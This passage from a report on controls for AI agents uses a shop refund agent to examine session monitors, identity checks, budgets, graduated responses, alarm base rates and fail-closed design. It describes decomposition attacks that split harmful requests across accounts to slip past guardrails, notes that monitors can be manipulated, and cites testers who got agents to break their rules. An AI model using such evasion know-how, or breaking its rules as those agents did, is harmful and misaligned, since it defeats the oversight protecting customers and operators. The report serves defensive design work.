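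To catch 85% of attacks in the heavier traffic, the new monitor disrupted 4.30% of harmless conversations and the ordinary one disrupted 9.01%. For a company with 10,000 harmless conversations a day, that would mean 430 disruptions instead of 901. This is a substantial improvement, but 430 would still be a lot for a support team to handle. Brown and colleagues also found that the new monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a large service would have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one.

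Similar requests may come from different people. The software would also group honest reports about a faulty batch of kettles, so the shop would have to check other evidence, such as the warehouse's records for that batch.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a service can't have both a low rate of false blocks and robust protection unless it can reliably link identities or has another independent signal. Single-turn guardrails face the same limit. Four customers who each ask one question can produce exactly the same records as one person with four accounts. A better language model can interpret the questions more accurately, but it can't determine from those records whether one person asked them all.

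Their tests used synthetic programming tasks and allowed the service to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same functions. They don't estimate how often real attackers divide their work this way. A service that accepts more false blocks could stop more attacks.

### Identity checks and the cost of an account

The most direct remedy is to find out who is behind each account by asking for a phone number, a payment card or an official document. Banking rules already require banks to identify their customers, and the 2025 benchmark paper suggests that AI providers could use that identification to trace where an account comes from. Opening and switching accounts may also create unusual patterns that a platform can detect.

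The shop already has some of this information, because refunds go to payment cards and parcels go to addresses. If forty accounts send refunds to one card, the shop can apply a single budget to that card. A shared address is weaker evidence. If the shop applied one customer's daily budget to a whole student residence, a few residents with legitimate refund claims would use it up for everyone else. Sun and colleagues note that dividing one attacker's history can let an attack through, while merging the histories of unrelated people can make them look like an attacker. The shop could enforce a limit when accounts share a card, but only request a review when they share an address.

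Even perfect identity checks wouldn't reveal that two real people are working together. They also wouldn't help against a thief who has taken over a verified customer's account.

A service can instead make new accounts expensive by charging a fee or requiring something such as a valid card. The attacker then pays for every account the attack uses up. The cheaper of the two attacks on image classifiers set off 288 alarms. If each alarm uses up one account, then at $2 an account the attack would cost $576, which may or may not deter an attacker, depending on what the attack is worth to them.

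The same fee would do little to protect the shop, where each false claim can bring in $95 and needs only one account. A fee high enough to make the fraud unprofitable would drive honest customers away. Charging for accounts works best when an attacker needs many of them to succeed once. It would be easier for the shop to keep its other per-account limits and also give new accounts a smaller refund allowance until they have a history of ordinary purchases. Honest newcomers would then need a clerk's help more often.

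### Authorisation by purpose and control over results

Some remedies, such as authorising an action only for a specific purpose, make it less important to know who is asking. A courier needs the recipient's address to make a delivery, but the person who sent the gift may not need it. If the shop releases the address only to the courier, and only for the current delivery, the stalker gains nothing by asking from four accounts.

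A provider of a coding agent could similarly let a company run security tests on systems it has shown it owns, and refuse the same work on other systems. The provider would have to verify ownership and keep the permission up to date. This approach suits professional customers better than a member of the public with one unusual question.

The service can also control what happens to a result. Sun and colleagues mention restricted tools, sandboxes (closed environments where code can run without affecting other systems) and controlled release of answers. If the courier arranges the delivery time with the gift's recipient, the customer never learns the missing details and has nothing to combine across conversations.

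The shop can hold each refund until the warehouse has scanned the returned kettle. Someone claiming refunds from forty accounts would then have to return forty kettles that the shop had sold. This check works without linking the accounts because it confirms that each refund is justified. But honest customers have to wait for their money, and some broken goods aren't worth sending back.

This kind of control works for actions that pass through the shop's own systems. Once an agent has given someone a written explanation, the service usually can't control how that person combines it with other answers. General-purpose assistants therefore depend more on linking sessions and accounts than the shop does.

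### Retention and privacy

A buffer of 30 prompts is small, but it may contain the most sensitive things a person has written. Questions about drugs, violence or an abusive partner can score as highly suspicious even when the person asking is a nurse, a novelist or a victim. The buffer Brown and colleagues describe also has no expiry date. A prompt leaves only after 30 others have scored higher, so for most people a single odd question could stay there for years.

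Keeping old records can harm detection as well as privacy. When Brown and colleagues tested the monitor that groups accounts, they found that it produced many false positives because ambiguous examples stayed in its memory too long.

How long to keep a record should depend on how many requests the harm requires. Blacklight, a defence for image classifiers, resets its shared record once a day. Feng and colleagues report that its developers estimated the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for each reset. A daily reset would not stop the stalker, who needs only four answers. The shop might keep the list of facts disclosed about a recipient for several months but delete ordinary chat transcripts much sooner.

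The shop can also store less. Chen and colleagues kept compact encodings of pictures instead of the pictures, partly because storing users' queries longer than necessary creates privacy risks. For the gift recipient, the shop needs only four yes-or-no entries and a date, not the customer's messages. This record is still personal data in the ordinary sense, because it shows that one named person has been asking about another. The shop should restrict who can read it and shouldn't use it for advertising.

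Another possibility is to show staff only summaries of many conversations. Anthropic presented its Clio system in December 2024 as a privacy-preserving way to study how people use AI. Clio groups millions of conversation snippets, which can reveal coordinated abuse. The 2025 benchmark paper criticises Clio's developers for publishing no quantitative evaluation and not considering defences for individual users. Regrouping all earlier conversations is also too slow and expensive for live monitoring, according to the 2026 paper.

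At the shop, a summary might show that forty new accounts have asked for refunds on the same kettle this week. Staff could investigate the kettle without reading anyone's messages. But to suspend an account, they would need to know which accounts are in the group, so the shop would have to keep that information and decide when staff may look it up. A summary of large groups also wouldn't reveal the stalker, who is one customer asking about one person.

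### Customers who cannot prove their identity

Identity checks exclude some honest people. A customer may have no passport, bank card or phone number in their own name. Others have documents but good reason to withhold them, for example because they are hiding from the kind of stalker the shop wants to stop. A database of identity documents would also attract thieves.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that strong identity checks reduce access and privacy. They list privacy-preserving credentials as one alternative. With one kind of credential, a trusted organisation checks a person once, and the person can then prove to the shop that they passed without revealing their name. If the organisation issues only one credential per person and the shop can recognise repeated use, the shop can also enforce a limit per person. But the organisation still has to do the first check, so people without documents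 may be no better off.

The shop can limit the exclusion by asking for proof only when an action requires it. Anyone could ask about products or opening hours without an account. A customer who wants a refund but can't pass the usual check could bring the kettle and the receipt to a clerk. This takes more of the clerk's time and doesn't much help someone who lives far from a store, so the shop would also need to accept them by post.

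## Combining the controls and setting their thresholds

One refund at the shop may have to pass a permission check, a budget, a single-turn guardrail and a session monitor. The shop has to decide what order to run these controls in, how they should affect one another, and how suspicious a session must look before the software inconveniences someone who is probably honest.

### The order of checks

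The office manager with four broken $95 kettles has already had two refunds today and asks the agent for a third. The model proposes the refund, and the software goes through seven steps. The session scores and their thresholds in this example are invented.

| Step | What the software does | The third refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Gets the user's identity from the login system | The manager's account |
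| 2. Role | Compares the call with the permission table | Own order, under $100, so allowed |
| 3. Budget | Reserves the amount | $190 of $300 spent, $95 reserved, $15 left |
| 4. Single-turn check | Has a judge compare the message and the call with the agent's job | A complaint about a kettle, so allowed |
| 5. Session score | Recomputes the score with the proposed call included | 0.20, below the warning threshold of 0.30 |
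| 6. Action | Sends the call to the payment system | $95 paid |
| 7. Record | Charges the reserved amount and logs the decision | $285 of $300 spent |

The fourth refund would fail at step 3, and the manager would have to ask a clerk.

If a call must pass every check, the sequence of checks affects the processing time but not the verdict. Suppose that fixed rules take 0.1 milliseconds per call and a language model takes 800, as in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, and that the rules block 100 of 1,000 calls. Running the rules first leaves 900 calls for the model and saves 80 seconds of processing. Fixed rules also give a definite reason for each refusal. An investigator can see in the log that a customer order belonged to another account, which is more useful than a model's assessment that the call looked suspicious.

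The software reserves the money before the slower checks so that another agent can't spend it while they run. If a later check blocks the refund, the software has to release the reservation. Calls that fail at step 2 or 3 never reach step 5, so the software has to add them to the session's record separately.

Some checks can run even earlier. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that software run all checks that depend only on the agent once, before a task starts. For example, it can check whether the agent has a registered owner. It can also compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's current definition with the registered one to detect unauthorised changes.

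All of this requires software that can intercept a call. A company that rents an agent from another firm may receive only logs of completed steps. It can then detect a bad refund and suspend the account, but it can't stop the payment.

### Feedback between the controls

The session score can change what the other controls allow. For example, the shop could lower a customer's daily refund budget from $300 to $200 when the score reaches 0.30, and require a clerk's approval for every refund when it reaches 0.45. Because the software stores the score after each turn, applying it at step 3 of the next call takes almost no time.

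Suppose the office manager had first asked about three strangers' orders. The permission check blocks all three requests, and the score rises to 0.35. The third refund would bring the day's total to $285, above the lowered budget, so the software sends it to a clerk. The clerk sees that the three order numbers each differ by one digit from the manager's own, concludes that they were typing errors, and approves the refund.

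The monitor can also compare each session with others in the same role. If supervisors averaged 12 customer records per session with a standard deviation of 4, a session with 14 would be only half a standard deviation above their average, though far above the clerks' average of 4. Separate baselines prevent many false alarms, but a shop with two supervisors may have too few supervisor sessions to calculate a reliable baseline.

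A false alarm can lead to further false alarms by lowering the manager's refund budget. If the next refund exceeds the lowered budget, the software refuses it, and if it counts that refusal as suspicious, the anomaly score rises again. The software should therefore ignore refusals that only the lowered limit caused. It should also never use a low score to grant more than the role allows, because a thief can keep the score low by asking a few harmless questions.

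### Microsoft's Guardian Agents

On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced products built on this kind of feedback. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, presented them as a way to contain agent risk and adapt protection continuously. Dynamic Agent Risk estimates each agent's risk from its identity, its activity, the data it can reach and signals from devices and networks. Dynamic Conditional Access tightens the agent's restrictions as the estimate rises. Dynamic Permissions limit an agent to what its task needs.

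Help Net Security describes an expenses agent that comes across suspicious instructions and then tries to do something outside its job. Microsoft's software could stop it from approving claims but still let it look through them. If the risk kept rising, the software could isolate or stop the agent. AI agents called Guardian Agents investigate why the risk changed and recommend or apply such measures. People keep control of objectives and consequential decisions.

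In TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*, Abdo argues that a model shouldn't be its own security authority and that the controls must sit where it can't tamper with them. The argument is sound, but Guardian Agents also rely on models. An evaluator quoted in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* warns that monitors can become targets too, because an attacker may influence how they interpret logs. Fixed limits on what a Guardian Agent may do would reduce the damage if it were mistaken or manipulated.

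The products can restrict a risky agent without locking out the employee who uses it, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. But the shop uses one agent for all its customers, so if the software restricted that agent over one suspicious conversation, nobody could get a refund. The software would have to assign the risk to the session or the customer's account instead.

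In October, these risk controls were mostly announcements. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) found no release dates for them in Microsoft's posts and cited a GeekWire report that they were in private preview. On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) moved Dynamic Agent Risk to preview and reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its management platform. That figure measures adoption, and neither it nor Help Net Security's account of the launch gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so it is unclear how often the system would restrict an agent that was doing its job.

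### Graduated responses

A system that can only allow or block an action has to respond to a slight suspicion the same way as to a near certainty. Kaptein and colleagues suggest three outcomes. The software can allow the action, block it and end the task, or "steer", which means pausing to give the agent a hint, alert someone or ask for approval. The shop could divide these outcomes further.

| Response | Harm to an innocent customer |
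|---|---|
| Log the session for later review | Loss of privacy if staff read it |
| Ask what the customer is trying to do | A few seconds, and perhaps some offence |
| Require a fresh login | Loss of access for someone without their phone |
| Lower the refund budget | A delayed refund |
| Allow reading but block changes | A parcel sent to an old address |
| Require a clerk's approval | A wait, possibly until the next working day |
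| End the session | Lost work and a repeated explanation |
| Suspend the account | No access to orders, refunds or warranties |

The table is only roughly in order of severity. For a customer who is moving house tomorrow, a blocked change of address may be worse than an ended session, after which they could start a new one and try again.

Different faults also call for different responses. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells agent controls, told IT Brew that a rogue agent is more often stuck in a loop that uses up tokens than orchestrating a grand attack. In that case, restarting that agent is enough, and suspending the customer's account would punish the customer for a software fault.

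To choose a response, software may have to combine several scores. Kaptein and colleagues use

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

where each π is one policy's estimate of the probability of a violation. If ten policies each return 0.05, v is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, so the software may interrupt an action that no single policy considers risky. The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the policies' risks are independent. If all ten react to the same unusual address, it counts one piece of evidence ten times. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that large sets of policies could block useful work in this way, and they recommend running new policies in a mode that only logs their results before enforcing them.

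### How many alarms are correct

Misuse is probably rare in the shop's traffic, and this makes even an accurate detector produce mostly false alarms. As an illustration, suppose that 100 of a million sessions are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions produces 90 true alarms and 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false ones. The share of correct alarms is

90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

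With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, there are about 100 false alarms, and roughly 47% of all alarms are correct.

People tend to overlook how rare the harmful cases are, an error called the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied the argument to detecting computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. In the illustration, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would make about 8% of alarms correct. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a detector for malicious commands produced far more false positives than its developers had expected.

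The share of alarms that are correct therefore means little without the base rate. *StepShield* (2026) reports that a language-model judge caught 95.4% of rogue agent runs, with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. About 60% of its alarms were correct in a test where 8.1% of runs were rogue, a share the paper calls realistic. If 1 run in 10,000 were rogue, about 0.17% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

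Repeated checks create more false alarms. Suppose that a monitor makes a new decision after every turn and wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns. If its errors are independent, it flags

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

of harmless sessions with 50 turns. To keep that share at 1%, the error rate per turn would have to be about 0.02%. Real errors tend to cluster, because a customer whose wording confuses the monitor once will probably confuse it again, so the actual share would usually be lower than 39%. The shop should measure false alarms per session as well as per turn.

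Combining detectors can help, depending on how the shop combines them. In the illustration, the shop could add a second signal, such as an unusual number of refunds, that flags 80% of malicious sessions and 1% of harmless ones. If the two signals err independently, the results are as follows.

| When the software raises an alarm | Malicious sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Correct alarms |
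|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both signals present | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| Either signal present | 98 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

Requiring both signals for an alarm removes 99% of the false alarms but misses 18 more malicious sessions. The reduction in false alarms depends on the two signals producing them independently. If the same honest customers, such as office managers with large orders, trigger both signals, all 9,999 false alarms remain and only 0.7% of alarms are correct.

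### Choosing a threshold

The share of correct alarms determines which responses make sense. Let p be that share, B the average loss that a response prevents when the alarm is correct, and C the average cost to an innocent customer when it isn't. The response does more good than harm if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose that asking a question costs an honest customer the equivalent of 50 cents and prevents an average loss of $95 when the alarm is correct. Asking is worthwhile if more than 0.5% of alarms are correct. That minimum rises to 2.6% for a clerk's approval that costs $5 and prevents a $190 loss, and to 58% for an account suspension that costs $400 and prevents a $285 loss.

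At the first illustration's 1% false-positive rate, only the question is worthwhile. At 0.01%, approval is too, but automatic suspension still isn't. The amounts are invented, and some harms are hard to express in dollars, but to do the calculation the shop has to state how much harm to honest customers it will accept. The calculation also shows why the same detector can be accurate enough to justify a mild response but not a severe one.

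Kaptein and colleagues set a similar goal for a whole organisation. Its agents should complete as much useful work as possible while the expected number of violations stays within a fixed risk budget. This requires scores that match real probabilities, so that about 70% of actions scored 0.7 are violations. Calibrating the scores takes many human-labelled past cases, and Kaptein and colleagues consider this the central open problem.

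### The load on reviewers

False alarms also take up staff time. If a clerk needs five minutes per alarm, reviewing the alarms in the first illustration takes about 840 hours per million sessions. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the review takes about 16 hours.

The *Living-off-the-Land* paper accepts more false positives, which analysts then sort through, rather than use a stricter detector that might miss an attack. That is reasonable only while analysts have time to examine each alert. The shop could instead estimate how many alerts its staff can review properly, perhaps 40 a day, and set the threshold to produce about that many.

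A language model can handle some of the review. On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) reported that its Triage Agent could handle about 80% of alerts in a typical queue of its Defender security product. That figure doesn't measure how often the agent's verdicts are right. Mistaken dismissals are also harder to notice than false alarms, because nobody reviews the case again. The shop should have staff check a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

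Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, quoted in Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk", partly because the system that an attacker would target often decides when to ask for a review. At the shop, the separate software that runs the seven steps should decide when to involve a person, and the model shouldn't be able to bypass that decision.

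### Delay and parallel agents

Permission and budget checks add little delay. Kaptein and colleagues argue that path-based rules can be nearly as fast when they use a short summary of the path, though they haven't measured this. Checks that use a language model are slower. If the single-turn judge takes 100 milliseconds and a session monitor takes a second, running both at once takes one second instead of 1.1. The gain is small because the monitor takes most of the time. Running two equally long checks at once would halve the total time.

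The software still has to wait for both results before it pays a refund. A one-second delay hardly matters for a payment that takes days to reach a bank account, but customers would notice it after every question about opening hours. The shop could skip the session monitor for tools that only read its public catalogue.

Parallel agents create another difficulty because they share the session's state. Suppose one agent reads Ben's record, which should place the session in the restricted state, while another prepares an email to Ana. If the second agent's software has an old copy of the state, the software sends the email without approval. Engineers call a system eventually consistent if its copies may differ briefly before they agree. Kaptein and colleagues describe eventual consistency as sufficient for most policies, but acknowledge that Kyvvu's product, which works this way, may miss violations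 when many agents act at once.

Strict consistency prevents the error by making each check use the latest state, which adds some waiting. The shop needs it for refund budgets and the restriction on emails, but its statistical baselines can be a few minutes out of date. The state can also change between the check and the action. To handle this, the software can number each version of the state and store that number with the approval. If the state's number has changed by the time the email is ready to send, the software checks again.

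### When a check fails

If the judge times out or the database with the session scores is unavailable, the software can fail closed (block the action) or fail open (let it through). Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires the control to work. They also call for backup systems and timeouts that block the action.

Failing closed causes more downtime as the number of checks grows. If a refund depends on five services that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all five work about 99.5% of the time, so the shop couldn't issue refunds for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. Failing open is worse for security, because an attacker could overload the monitor and then act without it.

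If the login system, the permission table or the budget counter is down, the shop can't tell whether a refund is allowed, so it should block the call. The agent could still answer questions about products. If only the session monitor is down, the software could switch to stricter fixed rules, such as a budget of $100 and a clerk's approval for every external email. Honest customers with small claims would hardly notice, and an attacker who caused the failure would have less access than before.

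If the software can't write to its log in step 7, it should block refunds, because an unrecorded payment wouldn't count against any budget. It should therefore store the reservation before making the payment and add the outcome afterwards.

### Testing the combination

To find out what each control contributes, researchers would have to test eight versions of the same agent: one with only the single-turn guardrail, three that add one control, three that add two, and one that adds all three. They would give every version the same mix of honest users and attackers. Some users would need several sessions or accounts, because budgets and linkage have little effect within a single conversation.

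Counting only the attacks caught would favour the full combination. If any control can block an action, adding another without changing the rest can only increase the number of blocks, including blocks on honest users. Researchers should therefore adjust the thresholds until each set of controls interrupts the same share of honest sessions, say 0.1%, and then compare the losses from attacks. They should also report completed tasks, delay and hours of review. Permissions and hard totals can't always be adjusted this way, so for some sets researchers would have to report both the share of attacks missed and the share of honest sessions interrupted.

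Recordings of past sessions aren't enough for this test, because a blocked agent or attacker may try something else. The test should also include human attackers. IT Brew reports that in a project for a professional services firm, human testers from Scale AI got agents to break their rules 68% of the time during a multi-turn task.

The number of harmless sessions in a test matters even more than the number of attacks. To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.01%, researchers need about 30,000 independent harmless sessions with no false alarms. Many tests of individual controls used a few hundred harmless cases or fewer.

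None of the studies of permissions, budgets and session monitors cited earlier makes this eight-way comparison. The nearest is *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), which measures how detection, alert merging and triage by a language model work together in a company's security monitoring. One complete pipeline, which used Google's Gemini for triage, retained 61% of attacks at 5.8 false positives a day in three test environments, and 57% of attacks in three new ones. The paper attributes this to a policy that is applied before the model reads an alert and determines whether the model may close it. The paper measures the load on analysts directly, as a combined test of agent controls should, but it doesn't test user roles, refund-style budgets or session scores.
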